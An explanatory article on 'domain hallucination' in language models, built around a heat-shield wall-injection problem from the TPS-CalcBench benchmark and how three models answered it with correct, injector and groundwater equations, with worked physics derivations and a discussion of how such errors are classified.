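# Domain hallucination in language models: how surface words can trigger confident reasoning in the wrong discipline

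## How a language model picks a method for a technical problem

Engineers and scientists use large language models, which are programs that produce text, for calculations as well as prose. One way these calculations go wrong is domain hallucination, in which a model solves a technical problem with the equations of an unrelated discipline, often in fluent and confident steps. *TPS-CalcBench* (Zheng, Qiao and Huang, 2026) used the term for a case in which words such as "porous" and "injection" seemed to lead one model to treat a heat-shield problem as if it belonged to another field. Such errors are possible because a model writes its solution a small piece at a time and many technical words belong to more than one field.

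### Writing a solution one token at a time

Before a model can process a text, software splits it into tokens. A token can be a single character, part of a word, a whole word or a punctuation mark, and in English it averages about three-quarters of a word, according to OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*. Common words tend to be single tokens, while rarer ones are split into several. In an example from *The difference between tokens and words* (2025), "trumpet" is one token and "flugelhorn" is four. The model uses the prompt, which is the text a user supplies, to compute a probability for every token that could come next. The software appends one of the likely tokens, and the model repeats the computation on the longer text. A one-page solution takes several hundred repetitions.

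The probabilities come from training, when an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the strengths of its internal connections, whenever the output is wrong. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that this process produces internal representations of patterns in the data, including word associations. Another mechanism, attention, helps the model prioritize the parts of the input that matter most for the task. *Tokens*, a set of Singapore government notes, describes models as learning "the statistical relationships between these tokens" and producing the next one. A model links seepage through sand to Darcy's law, the standard equation for flow through soil, because "groundwater", "sand" and "Darcy" often appear together in what people have written, not because anyone programmed the link.

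An engineer may recognise a problem as heat conduction before starting to solve it. A model's written solution often starts with the known quantities and a formula, which then becomes part of the input for every later token. The procedure has no set step for identifying the field. Reasoning models have room for such a step because they write long intermediate working before the visible answer, but nothing requires them to use it.

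Researchers have therefore tried adding the step by hand. For high-school physics and chemistry questions, *Take a Step Back* (2023) prompts the model once for the principles behind the question and again for a solution that follows them. *Schema for In-Context Learning* (2025) includes a prompt telling the model to first identify the "overarching subject and general category" of a problem.

### How early the answer takes shape

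Several experiments offer evidence on how early a model's solution becomes hard to change, though none tracked the choice of a discipline. They tracked final answers, multiple-choice options or decisions to use a tool, mostly in small models.

Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, sampled 64 solutions to each of 60 contest mathematics questions from two small reasoning models. They counted everything before the first "Alternatively" as the opening step, stopped the model there and made it answer. In one model, when that early answer was wrong, the finished solution's accuracy was 40% lower on average, and 33% lower even on the easier questions. The other model showed the same pattern. They also planted errors by changing the result of a correct solution by 1 or by 10 and feeding the altered solution back as the model's own opening step. Accuracy fell from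 94.8% with the unaltered text to 28.5% in one model, and from 71.4% to 37.0% in the other. This experiment is better evidence than the correlation that a wrong opening step causes wrong final answers. However, the planted error was a wrong number at the end of correct reasoning, so the finding applies to a wrong method only by analogy.

A finer version of the same test cuts off the reasoning after every sentence and records the model's answer at each point. Using this version, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* that Qwen3-4B, a small open model, changed its answer during reasoning in only 32% of queries. After the last change, it generated another 760 tokens on average. Some of this stability must come from easy questions, where the model's first answer is already right.

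Language models make some choices before they write any text. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, trained a simple classifier on a model's internal activity and could predict whether the model would call an external tool, in some cases before it had written a single reasoning token. Altering the activity flipped the choice in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and the test, and the written reasoning then often justified the flipped choice. If models choose equations in a similar way, a confident derivation is weak evidence that the model chose its equation carefully.

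In other studies, models committed later. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, found that reasoning passes through temporary guesses and then settles on a stable answer, often in a single step, well before the reasoning ends but not necessarily near its start. *Many Solutions, One Answer* (2026) tested puzzles with more than one valid solution by cutting the reasoning at 10%, 20% and so on, then restarting the model from each cut to see how often it reached the same solution. Commitment grew over much of the reasoning and jumped at the first trial assignment, a line such as "Suppose E4 = V2". Puzzles with several right answers are unusual, and models may behave differently on a calculation with one governing equation. Still, settling on a method in the first lines is best read as a common tendency, and extending that claim to whole disciplines is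 an inference.

### What counts as a hallucination

Hallucination in language models is "plausible yet nonfactual content", according to the definition Cossio (2025) adopts in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) likewise treats hallucinations as plausible falsehoods, a special case of the errors a model can make.

*Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) makes the usual distinction between factuality hallucinations, which conflict with what is known about the world, and faithfulness hallucinations, which depart from the prompt. In an example from *The Map of Misbelief* (2025), the prompt states that Google was founded in 2001 and the model answers 1998, which is true but unfaithful to the prompt. The same paper objects that the distinction confuses the source of an error with the standard used to judge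 it. The definitions have also changed as models moved from narrow tasks to open-ended writing, and *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) points out that the choice of definition affects what a benchmark measures.

An equation from the wrong discipline fits this scheme badly. Its fault is that it does not apply to the problem, even though the equation may be true and the answer may be consistent with everything in the prompt.

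### Governing equations, disciplines, sub-fields and regimes

The governing equation of a problem is the physical law or relation needed to derive its answer. For the current through an electric kettle, it is Ohm's law, V = IR. A 230-volt supply and a 23-ohm heating element give a current of 10 amperes.

A discipline is a body of knowledge with its own laws and quantities. Electrical engineering covers the current in a kettle, for example, and medicine a person's blood pressure. A discipline can also have sub-fields. Fluid mechanics includes pipe flow, which covers water running through a garden hose, and aerodynamics, which covers the lift on an aeroplane's wing.

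A regime is the range of conditions in which a theory holds. A stone that falls from rest covers a distance of ½gt², where g is 9.8 metres per second squared and t is the time in seconds, so it drops 4.9 metres in the first second. The same formula gives 17.6 kilometres for a skydiver's first minute, which is far higher than skydivers normally jump from. The formula leaves out air resistance, which has little effect on the stone in that first second but soon slows the skydiver's fall considerably.

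The governing equation is the most important of these choices, because correct arithmetic cannot make up for a wrong equation. Zheng and colleagues' marking scheme reflects this by giving formula selection 20% of the mark, the largest weight of its eight criteria.

### Surface features and deep structure

*Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices* (Chi, Feltovich and Glaser, 1981) describes the classic psychology experiment on how people choose a method for a problem. Eight physics doctoral students (the experts) and eight undergraduates who had just finished a semester of mechanics (the novices) each received 24 mechanics problems from a standard textbook, typed on cards. They sorted the problems by how they would solve them, without using pencil and paper.

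Both groups made about the same number of piles, 8.4 for the experts and 8.6 for the novices, but they sorted the problems differently. Novices put problems about blocks on inclined planes together, and grouped problems about merry-go-rounds with those about rotating discs. Experts grouped problems solved with the same law, such as conservation of energy, even when the objects had nothing in common. Experts also took longer, 45 seconds per problem compared with the novices' 30. Chi and colleagues used "surface structure" for the objects, literal physics terms and physical layout in a problem, and "deep structure" for the law that applies to it. A surface feature is therefore a word, object or phrasing that does not determine how to solve the problem.

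The researchers designed a follow-up set of 20 problems so that problems with the same objects needed different laws. One novice put two problems under "Conservation of Energy" because they mentioned energy, although the main principle in both was conservation of momentum. A graduate student sorted by law, but four of his placements disagreed with the researchers' analysis. They thought the wording had probably cued the wrong category. These examples illustrate the effect, but two people are too few to measure it.

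The earlier sample included only eight novices, and later work found a weaker contrast. Mason and Singh (2016) gave 25 problems to 403 students in three classes for *Categorization of Mechanics Problems by Students in Large Introductory Physics Courses*. The table shows the percentage of each group that used a given category, and the last column gives the lowest and highest percentages among the classes.

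| Category | 1981 novices (8) | 1981 experts (8) | 2016 students (403) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inclined planes | 50 | 0 | 18–24 |
| Pulleys | 37.5 | 0 | 2–16 |
| Springs | 75 | 25 | 23–52 |
| Friction | 25 | 0 | 27–55 |
| Newton's second law | 0 | 75 | 19–38 |
| Energy principles | 0 | 75 | 35–73 |

Beginners in the larger study sorted by objects less often and by laws far more often, though friction was an exception. The comparison is loose because only seven of the original problems survived, and the 1981 volunteers may have been out of the course long enough to forget some of it. In a longer paper, *Assessing Expertise in Introductory Physics Using Categorization Task* (2016), Mason and Singh also found a large overlap between graduate students and beginners in calculus-based courses. They cite Veldhuis, who repeated the 1981 study with more novices. His results supported the original finding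 but showed more complex behaviour among novices, and the advanced ones used both kinds of grouping.

*Expert and Novice Categorization of Introductory Physics Problems* (Wolf, 2012) describes a "plethora" of follow-ups to the categorization experiment, inside and outside physics. *The Boiling-Frog Problem of Physics Education* (Kortemeyer, 2025), which found that GPT-5 grouped exam problems by solution method, calls the experiment "notoriously difficult to replicate". The distinction between surface and deep structure is still useful for describing problems, but it is too neat as a description of how experts and novices differ.

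### Words that belong to several fields

Some surface features are words that several disciplines use. "Porous" can describe bone, a catalyst pellet in a chemical reactor, or rock that holds groundwater. "Injection" can involve a syringe, a car engine, molten plastic in a mould, or hostile commands sent to a database. A "boundary" can separate two gardens or two crystals in a piece of steel, and in fluid mechanics the boundary layer is the thin layer of slowed air along a wing.

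Such words are usually helpful clues, because the words around them narrow down their meaning. "Injection" next to "dose" means medicine, and next to "cylinder" it probably means an engine. People use clues of this kind very early in reading a problem. Chi and colleagues cite a 1978 study by Hinsley, Hayes and Simon in which college students could classify algebra problems quickly, sometimes after the first phrase. The words "a river steamer" were enough to suggest a problem about travelling with and against a current.

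Experts also use a problem's surface words. When eight novices and eight experts (graduate students) circled the words that helped them judge a problem's difficulty, the experts' choices were almost always a subset of the novices'. One expert, thinking aloud, named her first candidate principle after reading a fifth of a problem on average. Unlike a novice, she then checked whether it applied. Given a block that drops onto a spring from a height X above it, she took "dropped" and the height as signs of conservation of energy, then read on to confirm that the problem had a definite start and end and no friction. For a block of mass M and a spring of stiffness k, conservation of energy gives Mg(X + x) = ½kx², where x is the greatest compression.

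A novice given the same problem matched "spring" to F = −kx and the falling mass to F = Mg, then set the two forces equal. In magnitude this gives x = Mg/k, which is the compression at which the block would sit at rest and leaves out the height of the drop.

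## The wall-injection problem and three models' answers to it

Zheng and colleagues published TPS-CalcBench in April 2026 to test whether language models can do the calculations behind heat shields. TPS stands for thermal protection system, the layer that keeps a vehicle from overheating at hypersonic speeds (about five times the speed of sound and above). The benchmark has 420 problems that an experienced engineer would solve with equations rather than a computer simulation. Item L4_0015 is about gas flowing out of a heat shield's surface, but one model answered it with the mechanics of water seeping through soil.

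### How the benchmark works

All the problems come from the Chinese translation of one graduate textbook, John Anderson's *Hypersonic and High-Temperature Gas Dynamics*. Software extracted 4,560 candidates, and automated checks and human reviewers rejected more than 90% of them. About 44% of the rejects were passages of discussion that the software had mistaken for problems. Of the remaining 420, 170 need a single formula, 120 need two to four intermediate results, and 80 combine several areas of physics. The 50 hardest need iterative or linked calculations.

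Every model received the same system prompt, a set of standing instructions that comes before the problem. It described the task as a heat-shield engineering calculation and included instructions to give the solution steps and a final answer with units, but no worked examples. Any model that answered with soil mechanics therefore did so after being told the right field.

Each solution gets two scores. One depends on how close the final number is to a reference value. The other is the rubric score, which the paper calls KPI and which rates the quality of the reasoning from 0 to 100. A language model judge gives 0, 1 or 2 on each of eight criteria, and these grades are weighted to produce the rubric score. The right governing equation is worth up to 20 points. Reading the given values correctly, keeping units consistent and getting the arithmetic right are worth up to 15 each. Physical plausibility,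 interpretation and presentation are worth up to 10 each, and stated assumptions up to 5. Item L4_0015 asks for a derivation, so there is no final number to check and the rubric score is the one that matters.

### Gas entering a hot boundary layer

Many heat shields survive by giving off gas. The usual process is ablation, in which the surface wears away. According to NASA's *Thermal Protection Materials Branch*, the surface vaporizes or melts, and part of the solid underneath may decompose into gas. Another design, transpiration cooling, uses a separate supply of coolant. *Pressure-Velocity Coupling in Transpiration Cooling* (Hillcoat and Hickey, 2024) describes how the coolant passes through a porous wall into the hot flow, where it forms a protective layer.

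Either way, gas enters the boundary layer from below and reduces the heating. In *Implementation of a Blowing Boundary Condition in the LAURA Code*, Thompson and Gnoffo compared their simulations with wind-tunnel tests in which nitrogen flowed out of a porous model into air moving at five times the speed of sound. An outflow equal to about 0.6% of the oncoming flow reduced the heating at the tip of the nose by about 30%.

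To calculate the flow above a wall, an engineer has to specify a boundary condition, which describes what happens at the wall. No air passes through an ordinary solid wall, so the velocity perpendicular to it is zero. At a wall that gives off gas, that velocity depends on how much gas comes out. The task in item L4_0015 is to derive this relation from a fixed control volume, an imaginary box used to count what flows in and out.

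The words in such a problem are standard in this field. A Sandia National Laboratories manual page for one flow simulator is titled *Mass Injection Boundary Condition*, and Thompson and Gnoffo write about both "mass injection" and porous models.

### Deriving the wall condition

An imaginary flat box with area A and a very small height rests on the surface. Each square metre of the wall releases a mass ṁ_w of gas every second. The gas just above the wall has density ρ_w and moves away from the wall at speed v_w.

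Gas enters the bottom of the box at a rate of ṁ_w A. In one second the gas at the top moves up by a distance v_w, so a volume of v_w A leaves the box, with a mass of ρ_w v_w A. Some gas may also pass through the sides or build up inside, but both amounts shrink with the height of the box and vanish as the height approaches zero. What goes in at the bottom must then equal what comes out at the top:

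ρ_w v_w A = ṁ_w A

Dividing by A gives the boundary condition, ρ_w v_w = ṁ_w.

Suppose the wall gives off 0.1 kg of gas per square metre per second, and the gas has a density of 0.05 kg per cubic metre, about 4% of the density of air at sea level. Then the gas leaves the wall at v_w = 0.1 / 0.05 = 2 metres per second. At half the density, it would move twice as fast, because the same mass would take up twice the volume.

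This derivation does not depend on how the gas reached the surface. The gas could have seeped through pores, come through drilled holes or boiled off a surface with no holes.

The item is in the benchmark's hardest level, though Thompson and Gnoffo call the boundary condition for gas injection "fairly straightforward". In their simulations, a separate program supplies ṁ_w. They combine the relation with conservation of momentum and the equation linking the gas's pressure, density and temperature, then solve for the density, pressure and velocity at the wall.

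The boundary layer in L4_0015 is a reacting one, so a full answer also has to account for each chemical species. The overall flow carries a species away from the wall. The species also diffuses, which means that it drifts from where it is plentiful to where it is scarce. If there are no reactions at the surface, the balance for species i is

ρ_w v_w Y_i,w + J_i = ṁ_w Y_i,s

Here Y_i,w is the species' mass fraction in the gas at the wall, Y_i,s is its mass fraction in the gas coming out of the wall, and J_i is the rate at which it diffuses away. Adding the equations for all species gives ρ_w v_w = ṁ_w again, because the mass fractions add up to 1 and the diffusion terms cancel.

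If the wall in the example gives off pure carbon monoxide, and the gas at its surface is 60% carbon monoxide and 40% air, the flow carries away 0.06 kg of carbon monoxide per square metre per second. Diffusion must carry away the other 0.04 kg. The flow also carries 0.04 kg of air away from the wall, and the same amount diffuses back.

Equations for real heat shields need a few more terms. *An extended 𝐵′ formulation for ablating-surface boundary conditions* (Padovan, Vollmer and colleagues, 2024) includes reactions that turn solid into gas at the surface, and measures the gas velocity relative to the surface, which recedes as it burns away. It also allows gas to flow the other way, from the boundary layer into the porous material. The paper notes that the literature usually starts from an infinitesimally thin control volume, but its own derivation does not need one.

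### The three answers

Zheng and colleagues give answers from OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and GLM-5, from the Chinese company Z.ai. The table shows rubric scores.

| Model | Main equation | This item | Average, all items | Average, hardest level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | ρ_w v_w = ṁ_w | 100 | 87.9 | 98.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | ṁ_w = C_d A √(2ρΔP) | 20 | 77.7 | 58.4 |
| GLM-5 | v_w = −(κ/μ)∇P | 0 | 79.8 | 75.0 |

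GPT-5.2 placed a thin control volume at the wall, set the mass entering from the wall equal to the mass leaving into the fluid, and obtained the right relation. It then wrote that the flow of species i away from the wall must balance its diffusion. Zheng and colleagues quote the answer only up to this point. That balance is complete only for a gas that the wall neither supplies nor reacts with, such as the air in the example. The carbon monoxide would also need a supply term. The judge gave full marks on every criterion, so the rest of the answer may have included that term.

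#### The orifice equation

Claude Opus 4.5 treated the problem as one about a rocket's fuel injector, a part with small holes through which propellant enters the combustion chamber. It used the orifice equation, which gives the mass of liquid that passes through a hole each second. In the equation, A is the area of the hole, ρ is the density of the liquid, and ΔP is the pressure difference across the hole.

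The equation follows from Bernoulli's principle, by which a drop in pressure speeds up a fluid. For a liquid that starts almost at rest, ΔP = ½ρu², so its speed in the hole is u = √(2ΔP/ρ). Multiplying by ρA turns this speed into a mass per second. Real holes let less through, which the discharge coefficient C_d corrects for. With a hole of one square millimetre, a liquid as dense as water, a pressure difference of 5 bar and a C_d of 0.66, the flow is about 21 grams per second.

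*Mass Flow Rate and Isolation Characteristics of Injectors*, by Waxman, Zimmerman and colleagues, presents this as the form engineers typically use to design rocket injectors. It is reliable for common propellants such as kerosene and liquid oxygen, but nitrous oxide can boil inside the hole, and the equation then overestimates the flow. The equation that Zheng and colleagues quote from Opus is in everyday use, although they describe Opus's injector equations as fabricated.

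The orifice equation shows how much fluid a given pressure will push through a hole. In L4_0015, the outflow ṁ_w is already given, and the task is to relate it to the density and speed of the gas at the surface. The units also differ, since the orifice equation gives a flow in kilograms per second and ṁ_w is in kilograms per second per square metre. An engineer could use the orifice equation to estimate the coolant supply through a wall with drilled holes, but would still need ρ_w v_w = ṁ_w to find how fast the gas enters the boundary layer.

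Opus kept some of the aerodynamic setting, because its next step was to substitute the result into the boundary layer. That may explain some of its 20 points, which the case study does not break down. Zheng and colleagues report that both wrong answers scored near zero on the seven criteria other than formula selection. If those scores were exactly zero, the 20 points could only be a full mark for choosing the right equation, which Opus had not done. It seems more likely that Opus earned partial credit on several criteria.

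#### Darcy's law

GLM-5 wrote that it would apply Darcy's law for flow through a porous medium. In its equation, κ is the material's permeability, or how easily fluid gets through it, and μ is the fluid's viscosity. The pressure gradient ∇P is the change in pressure over distance, and the minus sign means that the fluid flows towards lower pressure. GLM-5 then related the rate of mass injection "into the soil foundation" to hydraulic conductivity, which measures how easily water moves through a material such as sand.

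The law dates from 1856, when the French engineer Henry Darcy published an experiment on water flowing through a column of sand, part of his work on Dijon's water supply. He found that the flow was proportional to the loss of hydraulic head, which combines the water's pressure and its height. Penn State's *Darcy's Experiments and Darcy's Law* gives the groundwater version as Q = KA(Δh/ΔL), where Q is the volume of water per second, A the cross-section of the column, Δh the drop in head, ΔL the distance over which it drops, and K the hydraulic conductivity. Replacing the sand with clay changes only K. For sand with a K of 0.0001 metres per second and a head that drops one metre every hundred metres, the flow per unit area is a millionth of a metre per second, or about 9 centimetres a day.

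Darcy's law predicts how fast a fluid seeps through a solid when the permeability and pressure gradient are known. Neither quantity appears in the wall condition, which describes the gas after it has left the solid. GLM-5 also got the direction wrong, describing mass entering the ground when the gas in the problem leaves the heat shield.

Darcy's law also applies outside soil. The Groundwater Project's *Darcy's Law* calls it the fundamental equation for flow through porous media and lists petroleum and chemical engineering among the fields that rely on it. It is also used in heat protection. Hillcoat and Hickey explain that most simulations linking a porous wall to the air above it solve a Darcy-type equation inside the wall. A separate program solves the Navier–Stokes equations, the general equations of fluid motion, for the air, and the two programs exchange results at the surface. Hillcoat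 and Hickey measure the strength of the coolant flow as the product of its Darcy velocity and density, divided by the same product for the oncoming air. The numerator of that ratio is the ρv of the wall condition.

Darcy's law could therefore supply v_w, which the mass balance would convert into ṁ_w. An engineer working on the inside of a heat shield might have written the first line of GLM-5's answer, but not the part about a soil foundation.

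### Whether "porous" and "injection" caused the error

Zheng and colleagues attribute GLM-5's answer to the words "porous wall" and "mass injection". The judge's comment, which they quote, describes how GLM-5 "abandoned fluid dynamics entirely" and derived a law for groundwater, but it gives no cause. The link to those words is their own interpretation of the output. It is reasonable because each wrong answer belonged to a field where one of those words is common.

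The paper is not fully consistent about which words were misleading. It warns about "injection" and "boundary" when introducing the case, but its analysis names "porous" and "injection". The case study summarises the problem instead of quoting it, and the summary does not include "porous". GPT-5.2 wrote "porous wall" in its correct solution, so if the phrase was in the problem, it did not mislead every model.

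Researchers could easily test whether the wording causes this mistake. They could pose the problem as written and again with "porous wall" changed to "surface" and "mass injection" to "gas leaving the surface", running each version many times. If Darcy's law turned up in 15 of 20 answers to the original and 1 of 20 answers to the reworded version, the wording would be the likely cause. Zheng and colleagues report no such test and no repeated runs of the original problem. Because a model can answer the same question differently each time, a single answer cannot show whether GLM-5 makes this mistake nearly always or one time in a hundred.

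Rare accidents also had many chances to occur. Twelve ranked models answering 420 problems give about 5,000 answers, and the authors chose this one to illustrate a type of error. If one answer in a thousand went wrong by chance, they would have had about five such answers to choose from.

GLM-5's answer may be due to something particular to this problem, such as its wording or a gap in what the model had learned, or to chance. General weakness is a poor explanation, because GLM-5 ranked third of the twelve models and scored 100 on another problem in the paper, where GPT-5.2 scored 20.

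Even if the words did matter, they may have led to the wrong discipline in two steps. In the quoted answer, Darcy's law comes first and the soil follows. "Porous wall" could have led to Darcy's law, the wrong equation for this problem, through a connection that also exists in heat-shield research. The law could then have led to soil, because people write about it alongside groundwater far more often than alongside spacecraft. No experiment has distinguished between these possibilities.

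It is also uncertain which words the models received. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their problems are framed in Chinese, that the translated textbook may have introduced ambiguity, and that the language may affect some models more than others. "Porous wall" and "mass injection" may therefore be English translations of the words in the prompt. This could matter because Chinese usually has one word for injecting a medicine (*zhùshè*) and another for injecting fuel (*pēnshè*), so a Chinese problem may suggest a particular field more strongly than its English version does. The paper gives the model outputs in English and describes them as verbatim, which makes it even harder to tell what prompt the models received. A test of trigger words would have to start from the original prompt and change the words in that language.

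## Telling a wrong discipline from a wrong sub-field and a wrong regime

Claude Opus 4.5 and GLM-5 both failed the wall-injection problem, but in different ways. Zheng and colleagues call the use of the injector equation context hallucination and the use of soil mechanics domain hallucination. They give one example of each but no rule for classifying new errors. A workable rule is to ask what would have to change in the problem for the borrowed equation to be correct.

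| Error | What would have to change | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regime error | A condition, such as speed, size or temperature | The free-fall formula for a skydiver's first minute |
| Context hallucination | The device, process or question, within the same discipline | An injector equation for gas leaving a heat shield |
| Domain hallucination | The discipline, along with its materials and setting | Seepage into soil for gas leaving a heat shield |

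The rule applies to the whole written solution, because the same equation can appear in several disciplines. The rubric score cannot replace the rule, since Opus's context hallucination and a regime error by GPT-5.2 on another problem both scored 20.

### A regime error with the right conclusion

The task in that problem, item L1_0037, is to prove the Mach number independence principle. The Mach number M is the speed of the flow divided by the speed of sound. When M is very high, several aerodynamic quantities almost stop depending on it. One is the pressure coefficient C_p, the extra pressure on a surface divided by ½ρV², where ρ and V are the density and speed of the oncoming air.

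GPT-5.2 used linearized supersonic theory, which assumes that a thin body disturbs the air only slightly. The theory's main equation is

(M² − 1)φ_xx − φ_yy − φ_zz = 0

Here φ is a function whose slopes give the disturbance in the air's velocity, and the subscripts mark second derivatives along the flow (x) and across it (y and z). GPT-5.2 multiplied the distances across the flow by √(M² − 1), which turns the equation into φ_xx − φ_y′y′ − φ_z′z′ = 0. M no longer appears, and GPT-5.2 took this as proof of the principle.

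The algebra is correct, but the problem still depends on the Mach number M through the body's shape, because the body is √(M² − 1) times as thick in the stretched coordinates. For a flat surface tilted at a small angle θ, in radians, linearized theory gives C_p = 2θ/√(M² − 1), which falls towards zero as M rises. This contradicts the conclusion that GPT-5.2 drew from the theory.

A valid proof can start from the equations for an oblique shock, the slanted wave across which the air's pressure jumps. This is the route taken by NPTEL, an Indian programme of online engineering courses. For a wedge, the equations give

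C_p = 4/(γ + 1) × (sin²σ − 1/M²)

where σ is the angle of the shock and γ is a property of the gas, about 1.4 for air. As M rises, 1/M² vanishes and σ settles at a value that depends only on γ and the wedge. The table compares the two theories' values of C_p for a wedge with a surface tilted by 10 degrees.

| Mach number | Linearized theory | Oblique-shock equations |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
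| 5 | 0.071 | 0.117 |
| 10 | 0.035 | 0.087 |
| 20 | 0.017 | 0.076 |
| Infinite | 0 | 0.072 |

Van Dyke's *A Study of Hypersonic Small-Disturbance Theory* states that linearized theory requires the body's slope to be small compared with that of the Mach cone, along which weak pressure waves spread. The cone's slope is 1/√(M² − 1), or 0.58 at Mach 2 and 0.10 at Mach 10. The wedge has a slope of 0.18, so at Mach 10 it is steeper than the Mach cone. The pressure changes are then no longer small compared with the surrounding air pressure, and the terms that the theory leaves out become essential. De Lauer (1950) calculated the flow over a 20-degree wedge and cone from Mach 2 to 12 and found that linearized theory departed from the exact solution above Mach 3.

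This difference affected the design of the X-15, an American rocket plane with a thick, wedge-shaped vertical tail. W. H. Mason (2016), in *Hypersonic Aerodynamics*, explains that in linearized theory the wedge's thickness does not affect how well the tail steadies the plane, and the steadying effect vanishes at hypersonic speeds. Newtonian theory treats air as particles that, when they hit a surface, lose their momentum perpendicular to it. The resulting pressure coefficient is C_p = 2 sin²θ, so a thicker wedge steadies the plane more at any hypersonic speed. Experiments confirmed the Newtonian result, and Mason credits the wedge tail with saving the X-15 programme.

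GPT-5.2's choice of theory counts as a regime error, because linearized theory would be reasonable for the same wedge at Mach 2. Its inference from the missing M was a separate mistake. Zheng and colleagues point out that a checker looking only at the conclusion would have accepted the answer.

The answer from GLM-5 that scored 100 also has a flaw, at least as Zheng and colleagues quote it. The formula given for C_p is f(K)/M², where K = Mθ, and f(K) is then said to approach 2 sin²θ, which would send C_p to zero. For C_p to approach a constant, f(K) has to grow in proportion to M². GLM-5 chose a suitable theory, but full marks from the judge do not guarantee that every step was right.

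### Darcy's law inside a heat shield

GLM-5's answer to the wall-injection problem is harder to classify, because heat-shield engineers use Darcy's law too. *Coupled Thermochemical Ablation and Rarefied Particle Erosion during Mars Entry* (Nam and Jo, 2026) simulates a porous heat shield along the path of the Schiaparelli lander, from 50 to 30 kilometres above Mars. Heat breaks down the shield's resin, and the simulation uses Darcy's law for the resulting gas moving through the pores.

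At the surface, Nam and Jo add this gas to the mass released by the charred material to get the total outflow, ṁ_w. They then solve for the gas's density and speed at the wall much as Thompson and Gnoffo do. The product of density and speed is ṁ_w, as the correct answer to L4_0015 requires. Their simulation therefore uses GLM-5's equation on one side of the surface and the correct equation on the other.

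This arrangement is not unusual. According to *An introduction to the derivation of surface balance equations* (Martin, Zhang and Tagavi, 2016), most programs that simulate heat-shield materials include Darcy's law implicitly in their equations for mass and energy. *Compressible boundary layers over isotropic porous surfaces* (2025) also includes a Darcy term in its boundary-layer solution for air flowing over and through a porous layer.

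Transpiration cooling is the strongest objection to calling Darcy's law foreign. In one set of simulations, Hillcoat and Hickey used a model based on Darcy's law, in which the coolant's injection velocity depends linearly on the pressure drop across the wall. They caution that the law describes the porous material in bulk and does not capture variations from pore to pore, but they consider it a good benchmark for a more detailed model.

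The evidence that GLM-5 was in the wrong discipline is therefore the "soil foundation" and the hydraulic conductivity, neither of which belongs in an answer about a heat shield. The equation alone is not enough, and neither is GLM-5's failure to derive the wall condition, since Opus also failed to derive it. If GLM-5 had stopped after stating Darcy's law, context hallucination would have been the fairer label.

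### Whether fields have natural borders

Darcy's law is part of fluid dynamics, although the judge wrote that GLM-5 had abandoned the field. Martin and colleagues explain that the law follows from averaging the Navier–Stokes equations over the pores. They also derive it for slow flow between two parallel plates a distance h apart, where the permeability is h²/12.

The label then depends on how broadly one defines the discipline. If the discipline is fluid mechanics, boundary layers, injectors and groundwater are all sub-fields, and GLM-5's answer could count as a context hallucination. If it is aerospace engineering, injectors are a neighbouring topic but soil is not. Zheng and colleagues seem to mean aerospace engineering, but they do not say so. They also use "domain" for the benchmark's eight topics, such as shock relations and radiation, which are much narrower than disciplines.

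Sub-fields overlap as well. Zheng and colleagues place Opus's answer in propulsion instead of ablation, but some rocket nozzles have linings that ablate. *Coupled Flow-Thermal Analysis of a Rocket Nozzle* (2024) models such a nozzle, including the gas that leaves the lining and reduces its heating. A problem about that gas would belong to both sub-fields. Opus's answer is wrong because of the injector hole, and calling the answer "propulsion" adds little.

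The borders between regimes are gradual too. Van Dyke defines flow past a thin body as hypersonic when the terms that linearized theory drops become essential. The speed at which this happens depends on the body's shape. He also shows that a single theory can cover both the linearized and the hypersonic range. W. H. Mason notes that hypersonic flow has no exact starting point and lists Mach 3 to 5 as one possibility.

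Fields could still be distinct inside a language model, even if they are not in nature. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) trained detectors to look for signs of hallucination in the activity of a model's neurons, the small units that make up its network. It used five models and six fields, training detectors in each field and testing them in every field. On a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, the detectors scored 0.783 in their own field and 0.563 in the others. This suggests that errors in different fields produce different patterns of neuron activity, though the detectors may have learned quirks of each set of questions. The study also tested for hallucinations in general rather than for borrowed equations.

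The three errors are best treated as differing in degree, with clear cases at either end. Anyone counting them should list the disciplines and sub-fields beforehand and have two people sort the answers independently. If the two often disagree about which answers are domain hallucinations, the count is unreliable.

### The dispute over the word "hallucination"

Zheng and colleagues define hallucination as the fabrication of formulas, constants or physical laws "not present in established theory". Darcy's law and the orifice equation are established, so the answers that used them don't meet this definition. Those answers and GPT-5.2's regime error fit another category in the same list, formula error, which covers choosing the wrong governing equation or using one where its conditions don't hold.

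The judge's tags add to the confusion because they include both "domain mismatch" and "domain hallucination", and the paper does not explain the difference. Later, Zheng and colleagues even cite GPT-5.2's use of a formula from the wrong regime as evidence about how severe hallucination is.

Other researchers also use "hallucination" loosely. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) reports that only 35% of recent papers on hallucination define it as confident incorrectness. Of the first authors surveyed, 95.8% said that hallucination should be distinguished from uncertainty, but only 16.7% said they had done so. Cossio describes a broader formal definition under which any mismatch with the one correct output counts as a hallucination, so an arithmetic slip would count too.

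Research on students' mistakes offers a plainer name. In *Taxonomy-Targeted Error Generation for Quantitative Reasoning*, Yang and Li (2026) use five classes of error adapted from a scheme for programming students. One class, "wrong choice", covers misclassifying a problem or choosing the wrong procedure. That describes the answers from both Opus and GLM-5 without implying that the models invented an equation.

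However, labelling an error "wrong choice" is partly a claim about its cause. The scheme has separate classes for a missing formula and for a misconception, and a written solution may not show which was responsible. In preliminary experiments, Yang and Li had separate AI agents produce each class of error, but the agents often produced a neighbouring class instead, especially when the two classes were misconception and wrong choice.

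Another objection to "hallucination" concerns the metaphor. In psychiatry, the word means a vivid perception with no external stimulus. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites critics who argue that a language model is indifferent to truth and therefore does not misperceive anything.

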